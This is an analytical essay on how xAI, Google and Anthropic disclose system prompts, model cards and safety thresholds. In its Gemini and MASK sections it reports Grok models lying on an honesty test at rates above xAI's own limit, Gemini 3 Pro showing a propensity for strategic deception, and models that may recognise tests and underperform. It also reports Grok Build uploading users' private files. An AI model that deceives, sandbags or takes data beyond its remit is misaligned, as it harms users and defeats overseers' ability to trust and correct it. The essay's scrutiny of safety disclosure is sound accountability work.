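At the time of Willison's post, someone at xAI had to copy new prompts to GitHub by hand. The dates on GitHub therefore record when xAI updated the public copy, possibly well after it changed the prompt in use. If a file goes two months without a change, the prompt may have stayed the same, or nobody may have copied the new version. Willison suggested that xAI publish each prompt automatically when it goes into use.

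Automatic copying would help, but it probably wouldn't have caught the July instructions. The files on GitHub are *templates*, meaning that they contain blanks which software fills in each time someone uses the chatbot. An invented example might look like this:

> You are Grok. Today's date is [date]. You are talking to [user's name]. [Extra instructions]

xAI can't publish what goes in the second blank, because it differs for every user and is private. (A security researcher found in 2024 that Grok's prompt began with the user's name, X handle and location.) The last blank is more of a problem. It could be empty, or it could hold a page of instructions, and the template would look the same on GitHub. Software can also attach text to the finished prompt without any blank in the template, which seems closer to what xAI described in July.

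To close this gap, xAI could save the finished prompt just before the model receives it, remove personal details, and publish any instruction that isn't in the template. Outsiders would still have to trust that the company did this honestly, unless an auditor could inspect the servers.

Users can do a cruder check by asking the chatbot for its prompt in several ways and seeing whether the answers agree. This worked in February. But chatbots can make text up, and Platformer warned against trusting the prompt that Grok produced when a user asked about the May incident. Researchers have a similar problem with leaked prompts. *AISPA* (2026), an audit of such prompts, found that copies from several collections largely agreed, but could not confirm that these were the exact versions in use.

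### What a prompt cannot show

Even the complete prompt would explain only part of what a chatbot does. The safety framework that xAI (2025) published in December lists system prompts as one of three kinds of safeguard. Reading the prompt doesn't reveal the other two, which are training the model to decline harmful requests and filtering its inputs and outputs.

In April 2025, The Decoder asked Grok again who spread the most misinformation on X. Grok no longer named Musk or Trump, even when the reporter rephrased the question. Yet xAI said it had not changed the prompt, according to *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). The Decoder suspected that xAI had adjusted the model in some other way. That is plausible, but different search results could also have changed the answers. When someone asked for transparency about these other methods of control, Babuschkin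 replied "Good point".

After Grok 4 came out in July 2025, users noticed that it sometimes searched X for Musk's posts before answering questions about controversial subjects. One search looked for anything Musk had written about Israel, Palestine, Hamas or Gaza. According to xAI's explanation, quoted in Willison (2025), the model reasoned that it was an AI with no opinions of its own and that xAI had made it, so it looked up what the company or Musk had said. If that is right, the behavior did not require a hidden instruction to agree with Musk, and a reader could have studied the whole prompt without predicting it. People discovered the behavior because the searches were visible.

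A second fault had a similar cause. Grok 4 has no surname, so when users asked for one, it searched the web, found jokes about the July posts, and sometimes answered "MechaHitler".

xAI tried to fix both faults by changing the prompts, and this time it put the changes on GitHub. One new line said that answers "must stem from your independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of Musk or xAI. Another told Grok not to trust outside sources about its own identity, and xAI later tightened the wording. Readers could see what the company had changed and test whether it worked, which is what the May statement had led them to expect.

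### The repository since July 2025

xAI describes its GitHub repository, *grok-prompts*, as holding the prompts for the Grok chat assistant and the @grok bot on X. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) listed what it contained: prompts for Grok 4 on the website and X, Grok 3, the bot, a feature that explains posts, and the text that xAI adds when other companies use its models. The institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, said that xAI updated the repository regularly.

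The list did not include the prompts for Grok's companion characters. 404 Media reported that Grok's website exposed them by mistake. One, for a "crazy conspiracist", told Grok to have wild theories about everything. A prompt like that is arguably of more public interest than the one for the explainer feature.

The record for 2026 is more mixed. In January, after users had made Grok produce sexualized images of women and children, Ashley Belanger read Grok's safety instructions on GitHub and reported in *Grok assumes users seeking images of underage girls have "good intent"* that xAI had last updated them two months earlier. The instructions prohibited sexual material involving children, but they also told Grok to "assume good intent" and said that the word "girl" in a request did not necessarily mean a child. Alex Georges, whose company sells AI safeguards, told Belanger that the wording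 was close to what a company might write if it wanted to look safe while still allowing a lot. Georges has a commercial interest in the subject, but the criticism was specific, and making it required access to the text.

In July 2026, the British member of parliament Jess Asato was suing xAI over sexualized images of her. JURIST's *UK lawmaker suing Musk's xAI to stop Grok generating sexualized images* (2026) reports that Grok's system prompt is central to her claim. Her lawyers quote the phrase "assume good intent" and allege that the prompt put no restrictions on sexual images of real adults. They also allege that xAI weakened its earlier safety filters, something a system prompt could not reveal.

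By late April 2026, Willison was calling Anthropic the only major AI lab that publishes the prompts for its chat products, in an entry on *55 posts tagged "system-prompts"*. This conflicts with the institute's list from five months earlier. xAI may have let the repository lapse, or Willison may have stopped counting it because of the mismatch in July. It is unclear which happened, or how often xAI updated the chatbot's prompts during 2026.

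The company did publish the prompts for another product, its coding tool Grok Build, that summer. In July 2026 users found that the tool could upload whole folders from their computers to the company's servers. One user reported seeing it upload a password database, documents, photos and videos. The company, by then using the name SpaceXAI, switched the feature off and released the tool's entire code, including its system prompts. Programmers can read the code that assembles each prompt and run the tool on their own computers, so they can check this disclosure far more thoroughly than the chatbot's. However, Willison noted that the release included no earlier versions of the code, so it doesn't show how the prompts had changed.

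### What Anthropic publishes and leaves out

Anthropic is the obvious comparison, since it dates the prompts it posts for its Claude apps and keeps the old ones online. Willison used this archive to list how the prompts changed between two versions of Claude. The Future of Life Institute notes that the archive covers the apps but not the service through which other companies use Claude. The archive also leaves out the descriptions of Claude's tools, such as web search.

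This is a large omission. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis, 2026) compared five of Anthropic's published prompts with leaked versions for the same models. The published prompts averaged 3,080 words and the leaked ones 20,215. The paper also tested whether the published text was genuine by measuring what share of its overlapping five-word sequences appeared in the leaked file. The share was between 76% and 94% for four of the models, but only 38% for Sonnet 4.6. The paper doesn't explain the lower figure.

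Safety policy also made up a smaller share of the leaked text (about 9%, compared with 35% of the published text), while instructions about tools and procedures made up a larger share (57%, compared with 17%). These percentages are rough, because the program that sorted the text matched the reference label for only 35 of 48 sample passages, and the leaked files may be incomplete or inaccurate. Still, someone who read only the published prompts would probably think Anthropic's instructions were mostly about safety and good conduct, when most seem to be about operating software.

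In Heimstädt's terms this is selecting, and whether it matters depends on what the missing parts contain. Most of the roughly 17,000 extra words seem dull, but instructions about when to search and which sources to use can change an answer as much as a statement of values can, as happened with Grok 4. Anthropic could reasonably argue that publishing some tool instructions would help attackers, but it could still publish the rest, or at least list what it has left out.

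Nobody seems to have published a similar comparison for xAI. Patsakis and colleagues collected leaked Grok prompts but had no dated archive from xAI to compare them with. A researcher with both leaked and published prompts could apply the same simple method to each version in the *grok-prompts* history.

### How much the disclosure constrained xAI

xAI deserves credit for publishing at all. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google and Meta had published no system prompts for their leading models, and neither had the three Chinese companies it examined. (OpenAI does publish the prompts for its coding tool, Codex.) *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026), a study of users' views on system prompts, says that most developers keep theirs confidential. If Google had used an undisclosed instruction in its chatbot for 16 hours, Willison would have had no published history to search.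 It would be unfair to mark xAI down for the mismatch while ignoring companies that published nothing.

The disclosure does well on several of the eight markers. It is specific, because it gives the prompts' actual wording. The prompts contain unfavorable material, some of which critics and Asato's lawyers have used against the company. GitHub keeps the earlier versions. Transparency also had an observed effect on a decision in February 2025, when users spotted a bad instruction and xAI removed it. That happened before xAI formally promised to publish its prompts, so the effect came from the prompt being readable, not from the repository.

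For a system prompt, the most important marker is whether the published version matches the deployed one, because readers want to know what the company is telling the chatbot now. xAI's versions did not match for 16 hours in July 2025, when the public had the most reason to check. A single mismatch that brief does not count as decoupling, and xAI's explanation that it was accidental is believable. But because xAI copied the files by hand, outsiders could not tell whether it was the only mismatch.

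The other two promises from May were also soon tested. xAI had said it would stop employees from changing the prompt without review, but the July change was to other code that added text to the prompt, so a review of the prompt alone could have missed it. xAI had also promised monitoring. According to its own timeline, staff noticed the bad posts on the morning of July 8 and disabled the bot on X at 3:13 PM, more than three hours later.

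xAI's formal commitment to publishing the prompts is also weak. Its December 2025 framework lists several kinds of information that the company "may publish", and system prompts are not among them. xAI made the promise in a social media post and stated no consequence for breaking it. Outsiders have found the repository useful enough that calling it symbolic would be wrong. But a Grok prompt published there is good evidence of what xAI has been willing to show, and weaker evidence of everything the chatbot receives.

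## Google's Gemini model cards

Outsiders can't rerun most of the tests in a model card, but they can check when the company published it and which results are missing. Google did badly on both measures with Gemini 2.5 Pro in spring 2025. It has reported on later flagship models promptly and much more fully, though some of the most important findings appear only in a separate report.

### Three weeks without a card

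Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, according to *Gemini 2.5 Pro* (2025), an evaluation by the security company Promptfoo. Google said the model beat competitors on industry benchmarks by "meaningful margins". *Google breaks its promises*, an article in the newsletter Transformer, noted that the announcement didn't mention safety and called the release one of the most irresponsible in recent memory. The model still had no card on April 9, when Fortune reported the omission in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025). Google published one 22 days after the launch, on April 16.

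Critics said the delay broke several promises. Besides its 2023 pledge to the White House, Google had signed a voluntary code of conduct on AI in October 2023. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, it also promised to "publicly report" its models' capabilities and risk assessments and to disclose whether outside bodies, such as government safety institutes, had taken part in the testing. But none of these promises included a deadline for publishing the report after a release.

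Google said the card wasn't due yet because the March release was experimental. This is partly reasonable, since a company may still be changing an experimental model, and a card can go out of date quickly. But paying subscribers could use this model from the start, and an experimental label doesn't make a dangerous ability less dangerous. The company also decides when to remove the label, and it may never do so. Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, the company's list of its cards, has no card for Gemini 2.0 Pro and explains in a footnote that the model "was released as an experimental model only".

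The first card raises a further problem for this explanation. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) states that the company carried out a range of safety evaluations "prior to release". If that meant the March 25 release, Google already had the results when the public got the model but published them later. If it meant a later release, people were using the model before Google had finished testing it.

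### What the first card contained

Much of the seven-page April card described the training data in general terms, the hardware, and how the model's benchmark scores compared with its rivals'. Google gave the results of five automated safety tests, but only as changes from an older model, Gemini 1.5 Pro. For example, violations of its safety policies in text fell by 3.6 percentage points, which could mean a drop from 4% to 0.4% or from 40% to 36.4%.

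The main safety limitations Google admitted were that the model refused too many harmless requests and could sound "preachy". Google mentioned testing for dangerous capabilities under its Frontier Safety Framework but gave no results, saying that reports would follow "at regular cadences, including one coming soon". An AI governance expert called the card "meager" and "worrisome" in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025).

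Google DeepMind's updated *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), dated May 9, omits the sentence in the earlier introduction about a report coming soon. The two versions can be compared because another website kept a copy of the first. Google's list gives only the date of each card's latest update, so readers could not have learned of the change from it.

Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025), a much fuller technical report, is dated June 17, twelve weeks after the launch. Google had said in its April card that such a report would come only after the 2.5 models were generally available, so it could argue that the report was on schedule. By November, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) could describe Google's cybersecurity tests in some detail. It also noted that the model had crossed an alert threshold for helping with cyberattacks. Google sets this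 threshold below the capability threshold so that it has warning before a model gets there.

The April card gave no indication of this. Google updated the model during the spring, so the alert may have concerned a later version than the one people first used. Still, the card described the model's tone but not how well it could help a hacker.

### The lawmakers' letter

In August 2025, 60 UK lawmakers signed an open letter, published by the activist group PauseAI, accusing Google of "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". They objected to the delay and to how little the first card disclosed. They also complained that Google had refused to confirm whether government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute had tested the model. Nolan (2025) reported Google's response in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*.

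A Google DeepMind spokesperson replied that the company was keeping its public commitments. The spokesperson added that the institute and other outside testers checked Google's models, and that "Gemini 2.5 is no exception". This more or less confirmed what the lawmakers said Google would not confirm. The part of the statement that Nolan quotes does not address the three-week delay.

The lawmakers asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, which would end the exemption for experimental releases. They also asked for a fixed timetable for safety reports, the names of outside testers, and the dates of their tests.

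### From Gemini 3 to Gemini 4

Google met part of this with its next flagship, Gemini 3 Pro, released on November 18, 2025. It published the model card no later than that day, which its list gives as the date of the card's latest update. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) is only eight pages long, but one page is a table of results for five kinds of severe risk, including biological weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation. Google concluded that the model had reached none of the company's capability thresholds, called "critical capability levels". The card also shows that two automated safety scores were slightly worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Google said its staff had reviewed the cases involved by hand and found that nearly all were false alarms or not serious.

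The more uncomfortable findings are in a separate document, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). Outside testers found that the model had "a substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances". In its own tests, Google found that the model used manipulative cues more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro did. Google argued that the model was too poor at stealth for its deception to be likely to cause severe harm, and that the extra cues didn't seem to make it more persuasive.

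Neither finding is in the eight-page card. Its entry on misalignment says only that the model solved 3 of 11 challenges in situational awareness and 1 of 4 in stealth. The main risks the card names are jailbreaks (tricks that get around a model's safeguards) and worse answers in long conversations. Google did link to the longer report, and it could have chosen not to disclose the deception at all. But I suspect few journalists or customers who opened the card also read the report.

 

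The report also only partly met the lawmakers' request about outside testers. Google named Panoplia Laboratories, which ran a biology trial using an earlier Gemini model, but referred to the groups that tested Gemini 3 Pro as "third party evaluator(s)". Those groups tested "a similar earlier version" of the model, which Google judged not materially different from the final one.

Google published less about the models that followed Gemini 3 Pro. In July 2026, Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety* page, which is supposed to link to its full safety reports, still listed only the one for Gemini 3 Pro. Google DeepMind published its *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) in February, and then relied on its assessment of that model when it assessed 3.5 Flash. In the May model card, *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026), Google DeepMind argued that the newer model had no "meaningful new capabilities" that mattered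 for severe risks. Yet the card shows 3.5 Flash beating 3.1 Pro on several coding and agent benchmarks, including a test of command-line work (76.2% against 70.3%), and those skills could plausibly help with hacking. Google ran additional cybersecurity tests and reported that the model was still below the threshold, but it gave no scores.

The cards for these smaller models also rely heavily on one another. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* card refers readers to the 3.5 Flash card for acceptable uses, and that card refers them to the one for Gemini 3 Flash. This avoids repetition when models are nearly identical, but readers have to trust that the older text still applies.

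Google returned to full reporting with Gemini 4 Argon. Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced the model in *Gemini 4 Argon* on September 30 and wrote again on October 13, when Google made it available to everyone. The model card is also dated October 13. Two hours after the launch post, Google published Dragan and Popa (2026), *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), from the same month, is more than 90 pages long and has sections on how well the safeguards resist jailbreaks and on whether the model might recognize a test and deliberately do badly.

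### Comparing the cybersecurity sections

A model reaches Google's capability threshold for cyberattacks if it gives attackers enough help to cause additional harm "at severe scale". To see how close Gemini 3 Pro was, Google gave it 12 hard challenges, each testing a single skill, such as writing code to exploit a known weakness. The model solved 11, enough to pass the alert threshold, while the Gemini 2.5 models solved 6. Google also gave it 13 new challenges that each simulate an attack from start to finish, and it solved none. Google's experts reviewed the results and decided the model had not reached the capability threshold.

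Much of this is usefully specific. Google disclosed that the model had found unintended shortcuts in two of the 11 challenges, which Google still counted as solved. It also said that it ran each challenge between 10 and 200 times and counted a single success as a solution. The number of attempts matters because a model that succeeds 2% of the time has about an 18% chance of solving a challenge in 10 attempts, but about a 98% chance in 200.

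Google's decision about whether a model has reached the threshold is much harder to check. Google doesn't say how many of the 13 new challenges a model would have to solve to qualify, and it describes the results on those challenges as preliminary. Two experts could reach different conclusions from the same figures without either breaking a published rule.

OpenAI also uses a simulated network, called a cyber range, to test whether a model can carry out a longer attack. Its card for *GPT-5.5 Instant*, a 2026 model, differs from Google's mainly in what follows from the results. OpenAI treats the model as having "High" capability in cybersecurity, a first for its Instant line, and its safety framework requires safeguards for models with that label. Google kept its safeguards in place for Gemini 3 Pro "as a precautionary measure". Readers of OpenAI's card can therefore see which rule applies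 and could object if the safeguards were missing. This doesn't make OpenAI stricter, because the two companies define their thresholds differently and tested different models.

Anthropic had no formal capability threshold for cyberattacks when it published its system card for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, but it acknowledged in the card that the model had done so well on its existing cyber tests that they could no longer track its progress. Google had a similar problem, and said in the Gemini 3 Pro report that it had dropped some older tests because they added little. Readers need to know this because they can learn little about how dangerous a model is from a nearly perfect score on an easy test.

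### Page counts

In an online discussion in July 2026, people compared the companies by the length of their documents, citing 319 pages for Anthropic's Fable, 77 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and 26 for Gemini 3. Gemini 3's model card has eight pages and its separate safety report runs past page 18, so the count of 26 must include the report, either alone or together with the card. Judged by page count, Google looks about three times as open when the report is included as when only the card is counted.

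Seven pages are too few to explain the methods behind five kinds of dangerous-capability test, but length is otherwise weak evidence of a model card's substance. The first Gemini 2.5 Pro card had seven pages and no results from those tests, while the Gemini 3 Pro card had eight pages and results for all five areas. A company can also fill a long card with benchmark charts. Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon has more pages than the one on GPT-5.6, but that doesn't show which company tested its model more carefully.

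### Scoring transparency

The Stanford-led Foundation Model Transparency Index is a more careful way of counting. It scores companies on 100 indicators covering subjects such as training data, risk mitigation and economic impact. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) summarizes the 2025 edition, which covered 13 companies. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14. The average was 40, down from 58 the year before. Meta fell from 60 to 31 and the French company Mistral from 55 to 18. The researchers mentioned Google's delay with Gemini 2.5 as one of the year's notable changes in practice.

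Some of the fall in the average comes from changes to the index. The researchers revised the indicators for 2025 and added four companies, all of which ranked in the bottom half. Excluding just xAI and Midjourney would raise the average to about 45. The added companies can't explain why Meta's and Mistral's scores fell so far, though the revised indicators may explain part of it.

The index scores only disclosure, so a company could earn points for clearly describing a weak test, while one that ran a demanding test but didn't disclose it would earn none.

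Earlier research on model cards also looked mostly at how complete they were. *Systematic analysis of 32,111 AI model cards* (Liang et al., 2024) studied cards on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Developers filled in the section on training most often, and those on environmental impact, limitations and evaluation least often. The researchers also wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had poor ones or none, and found that weekly downloads tended to rise afterwards. Better documentation may simply have helped people use the models, but the result also suggests that a good card can win customers without any change to the product.

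### How far Google's reporting improved

Google's clearest improvement is in timing. It published the model cards for both Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 4 Argon on the day of release. The promises Google made in 2023 and 2024 evidently weren't enough on their own, but it is harder to know what caused the change. The lawmakers' letter may have helped, but the EU's rules for general-purpose models began to apply in the same month. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has also required large developers to publish a report when they deploy a new frontier model.

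Google describes its tests specifically but is vague about what result would count as dangerous. It has become much more willing to publish unfavorable results since the "preachy" card of April 2025. A company interested only in approval would probably have left the deception finding out of the long report as well as the short one.

None of these documents shows Google delaying or cancelling a launch because of a test. In the card for Gemini 3.5 Flash, however, Google wrote that it ran the additional cybersecurity tests because earlier Gemini 3 models had reached the alert threshold. If that is accurate, a threshold Google had set in advance at least led it to do testing it might otherwise have skipped, though it didn't publish the scores.

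## xAI's numerical threshold for dishonesty

xAI set a numerical limit for dishonesty, while Google hasn't said how many simulated attacks a model would have to complete before the company called it dangerous. In August 2025, xAI made it a condition of deployment that a model lie less than half the time on a standard test, a commitment that is very easy to check. Six days later, it published a model card reporting a rate of 71.9% for a model already available to customers.

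### Two drafts and a late framework

xAI (2025) published a first draft of its safety framework on February 10, 2025. It promised an updated version within three months and said the policy would cover only future models that were not yet in development. A second draft ten days later, also from xAI (2025), repeated the promise. Even counting from the second draft, the new version was due by May 20. It came out on August 20.

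Most of the limits in the first draft were blanks with example values. The limit for lying, measured by a test called MASK, read "<X% lying on MASK (e.g. <50%)". xAI gave similar examples for how strongly a model values power and whether it resists people changing its values. Some of its example limits for biology and hacking were stricter than existing models could meet. For instance, it suggested 15% on a test of practical virology when the best language models scored 35.4%.

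The August version (xAI, 2025) kept only the limit on lying from that list. It made deployment conditional on "maintaining a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK". For biology and chemistry, xAI promised instead that its models would answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on an internal test. This may well be a better measure, since it covers what a model will tell people and not just what it knows, but outsiders can't see the questions.

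Some of the wording also became weaker. In February xAI wrote that it "would" shut down a system if running it made a catastrophe materially and unjustifiably more likely, but in August it wrote that it "may" do so.

The December 2025 version kept the one-in-two limit. xAI stated that this version complied with California's SB 53. It added reviews of test results before deployment and periodic audits by "risk owners", the people responsible for particular risks. It repeated a sentence from August about plans to add more thresholds, but did not add any.

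### How MASK tells a lie from a mistake

MASK (Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge) is a set of 1,000 questions that measures whether a model sticks to what it believes when it has a reason to lie. According to xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), the tester first puts the model in a scenario where lying is advantageous and records its answer. The tester then uses a separate scenario to find out what the model believes, and compares that belief with the recorded answer.

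In an invented example, a prompt casts the model as a carmaker's publicist, and a journalist asks whether the company has ever recalled a car. If the model consistently answers in the separate scenario that there was a recall but tells the journalist there was none, it has lied. If it wrongly believes there was no recall and says so both times, it has made a mistake, which doesn't count as a lie. Its answer also doesn't count as a lie if it has no consistent belief about the recall, or if it evades the question without contradicting itself.

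The dishonesty rate is the number of questions on which the model explicitly contradicts its own consistent belief, divided by the total number of questions. A model could lie on 499 of the 1,000 questions and still pass. Dividing by all the questions also makes a model with few consistent beliefs look more honest. If a model lies on 430 questions but has a consistent belief on only 800, its rate is 43%, although it lied on 54% of the questions on which it had a consistent belief. xAI doesn't report how many questions the model has no consistent belief on.

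### Grok's scores against the limit

| Model | Date of card | Dishonesty rate | Distance from the 50% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | August 20, 2025 | 43% | 7 points below |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | August 26, 2025 | 71.9% | 21.9 points above |
| Grok 4 Fast, with reasoning | September 19, 2025 | 47% | 3 points below |
| Grok 4 Fast, without reasoning | September 19, 2025 | 63% | 13 points above |
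| Grok 4.1, with reasoning | November 17, 2025 | 49% | 1 point below |
| Grok 4.1, without reasoning | November 17, 2025 | 46% | 4 points below |
| Grok 4.20, single agent | April 7, 2026 | 27% (modified test) | 23 points below |

xAI published Grok 4's score on the same day as the limit, when the model had been out for more than a month. It achieved that 43% with an instruction in the system prompt telling Grok 4 to be honest. According to xAI the instruction sharply reduced deception, but it didn't publish the score without it, so Grok 4 might otherwise have failed.

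The reasoning version of Grok 4.1 lied on 49% of the 1,000 questions, which put it one point, or about ten questions, under xAI's limit. If we treat the questions as a random sample, the standard error is √(0.49 × 0.51 / 1,000), or about 1.6 points, so a new set of questions could easily have put it over the limit. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) says honesty training lowered the rate at which the model lies, but it gives no figure from before the training, and both versions of Grok 4.1 did worse than Grok 4.

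xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports a score of 27% on a "modified version" of MASK but doesn't explain what was modified. It compares this with 43% for Grok 4, the same figure xAI had reported for the original test, so the apparent big improvement may come from comparing scores on two different tests. The comparison also leaves out Grok 4.1. xAI didn't score the model's second mode, in which several agents work together, because MASK's prompts interfere with the agents' instructions.

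None of these five cards mentions the limit. A reader would have to find the framework and do the subtraction.

### What happened above the limit

xAI never wrote down what it would do if a model failed. In the August framework it said it would "balance various factors" when deciding on deployment, and that the benefits of a release might outweigh the risks a particular benchmark had identified. It didn't name the person or committee who would decide.

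The February draft was closer to a rule. In it, xAI said that it intended to have adequate safeguards in place before any broad deployment, and that safeguards were adequate "only if" the model's scores were within the stated thresholds. Together, these sentences imply that a model over the limit isn't ready for broad deployment. xAI could still have released such a model, but only by relying on the exception for benefits that outweigh risks, which was also in the draft. The August version omitted the "only if" sentence.

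Grok Code Fast 1, a coding tool, was the first model to exceed the limit. xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) suggests that safety training may have contributed to the 71.9% dishonesty rate by teaching the model to answer any request that didn't show clear intent to do something prohibited. xAI said the result raised no serious concerns because it didn't expect people to use the model widely as a general assistant.

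That argument is reasonable but incomplete. In the same card, xAI acknowledged that people could use the model for general chat, and gave that as the reason for running most of the same tests as for Grok 4. Honesty also matters in a coding tool, which can report a bug as fixed when it isn't. xAI later built a test for such false claims. Because xAI didn't mention the framework in the card, readers can't tell whether it had applied the exception or overlooked the limit. The model was also already in use when the card was published. In its announcement of Grok Code Fast 1, xAI wrote that it had "quietly released" the model under a codename the week before.

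Grok 4 Fast met xAI's threshold when it reasoned before answering and failed when it didn't. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) shows that a short instruction to be truthful cut the dishonesty rate to 21% with reasoning and 54% without, so the model would still have failed without reasoning. But xAI's deployed system prompt contained no explicit instruction against deception, even though xAI had said in its framework a month earlier that it uses the system prompt to tell its models not to deceive users, and another passage in the card says that Grok 4 Fast has this safeguard. xAI advised developers who especially needed truthful answers to add the instruction themselves.

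We know about this mismatch only because xAI disclosed it. The mismatch also shows that the limit was less precise than it looked, because xAI hadn't said whether every mode of a model had to pass or which system prompt to use in the test. xAI doesn't describe holding back a release because of a MASK score in any of these documents.

### A consequence without a number

The current framework took effect on June 30, 2026, and contains neither MASK nor any numerical limit on lying. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) reports that xAI has published no account of this or any earlier revision. xAI now promises to release a model only if it determines that the risks are "acceptable", based on "an overall judgment" of all the evidence. The framework refers to thresholds and risk tiers without specifying them.

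The new rule is stronger than the old limit in one way, because xAI now makes its evaluations a precondition for public release and says it will "only proceed" if the risks are acceptable. It is also reasonable not to let a single benchmark decide a launch, since a test can be flawed and a company can train its model to do well on it. But xAI decides what counts as acceptable, so an outsider who could have caught it exceeding the old limit would find it very hard to catch it breaking the new rule.

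xAI still reports a version of the test. Two weeks after the new framework took effect, xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) gave a dishonesty rate of 0.67% and called it "a release indicator rather than a pass/fail result". The test was now "MASK-Rectified", which doesn't count an answer as a lie if the model is obviously playing a role. The change is defensible, because an actor who says false lines isn't lying. However, it makes the score impossible to compare with Grok 4.20's 27%, and xAI didn't regrade an older model to show how much of the drop came from the new rule. The rate on the new test rose to 1.90% in xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026). xAI corrected that card's MASK result five days after the card's original date, without giving the earlier figure in its changelog.

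### Whether the number was worth having

The main argument for publishing a number is that people can criticize it and press the company to tighten it, which is hard to do with a vague promise. The first part of this argument proved correct. Anyone can calculate that xAI released a model 21.9 points over its own limit, because xAI also published the scores, for which it deserves credit. Google's cyberattack threshold doesn't allow an equivalent calculation.

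About two weeks after the August framework came out, *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objected that MASK, the benchmark xAI used for its dishonesty limit, "has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment risk". xAI hadn't replied when the newsletter AI Lab Watch republished the post a week later. The company kept the same limit in December and dropped it in June.

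I think the post somewhat overstates its case, since a model that readily says things it believes to be false is harder to supervise. But MASK mostly measures whether a model will lie when a scenario pressures it to. A model could pass and still deceive its developers for its own reasons, especially if it recognized the test, and xAI acknowledges in the framework that models may behave differently when they recognize they are being tested. So even perfect compliance with the limit might have done little to reduce the risk of loss of control, which xAI adopted it to address.

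Critics of such numbers also argue that a limit which current models already meet requires nothing of the company. xAI's choices partly support this. It kept the one limit that Grok 4 met and dropped several that existing models would have failed, though it probably didn't pick the 50% figure to suit Grok 4, since that figure dates from February. But the limit wasn't too easy, because enforcing it would have meant improving or withholding Grok Code Fast 1 and one mode of Grok 4 Fast within a month.

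The limit was specific enough to show when a model exceeded it, but xAI stated no consequence for doing so, and the limit had no visible effect on any release. Measuring dishonesty may have had more effect than setting a limit, since xAI later trained Grok 4.1 to be honest, though it might have done that without a framework. xAI could have stated a consequence short of banning release, such as publishing its reasons whenever it deployed a model above the limit. It would then have had to mention the limit in the model card for Grok Code Fast 1.

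## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and its dropped pause commitment

Unlike xAI's limit on lying, Anthropic's safety framework carried a costly consequence. The company would stop training and releasing models if its safeguards fell behind them. Anthropic made this commitment in September 2023 and withdrew it in February 2026, having never announced a pause under it. Nine months later, it delayed training its next model so that the company could work on safeguards, although none of its published rules seems to have required the delay.

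### How the 2023 policy worked

Anthropic was the first company to publish a safety framework of this kind, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a review by Williams and Freund on the blog of the research organization GovAI.

The policy promised that if a model reached a capability threshold, Anthropic would have a matching set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level or ASL, in place before going further. ASL-3, for example, was mainly for models that could help people with fairly modest resources and expertise make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left the higher levels largely blank, expecting to fill them in once it knew more about such models.

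Suppose a test suggested that Anthropic's next model might be able to coach a biology student through making a dangerous virus. Anthropic would have to build the ASL-3 safeguards before the model reached that point. If it didn't, it would have to stop work on the model until the safeguards were ready. Anthropic hoped the threat of a pause would mainly affect its own staff, by giving them a reason to finish the safeguards early. In the post announcing version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) called it an "internal forcing function".

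The early policy depended on noticing a dangerous ability in time, so it called for testing every three months, with a margin large enough that a model could not cross a threshold unnoticed between tests. These rules were precise enough to reveal small failures. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted in the policy's update log that it had finished one round of tests three days late, left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, and, in one area, not designed the tests to establish the margin (Anthropic, 2026). It judged that none of this had made its models appreciably less safe. It then extended the interval to six months and dropped the fixed margin, arguing that rushing made the tests worse and that nobody could yet calculate such a margin with confidence.

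### ASL-3 in practice

Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It has since said that its thresholds were much more ambiguous than it expected. Its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't argue that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't show that the risk is high either. It supported a long laboratory trial to get better evidence, and the results were still ambiguous. Anthropic says it put the safeguards in place as a precaution in doubtful cases.

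ASL-3 covers misuse and theft of the model. Anthropic tries to prevent misuse with classifiers, separate AI programs that read users' requests and the model's answers and block material that could help with a weapon. Trusted users can get exemptions. The company also pays outsiders who find ways around the classifiers. To prevent theft, it has to protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because a thief who copied them could run the model without the classifiers. Its plans from October 2024 included giving staff only temporary access to the weights, requiring more than one person to approve that access, and planting fake weights to catch intruders.

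Anthropic says it did this "at reasonable costs to the operation of the company" but gives no figure. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, stressed how much effort the safeguards had taken, according to Williams and Freund. Both descriptions may be accurate, but without figures for computing power, staff time or lost customers, outsiders can't tell how much the policy had required of the company.

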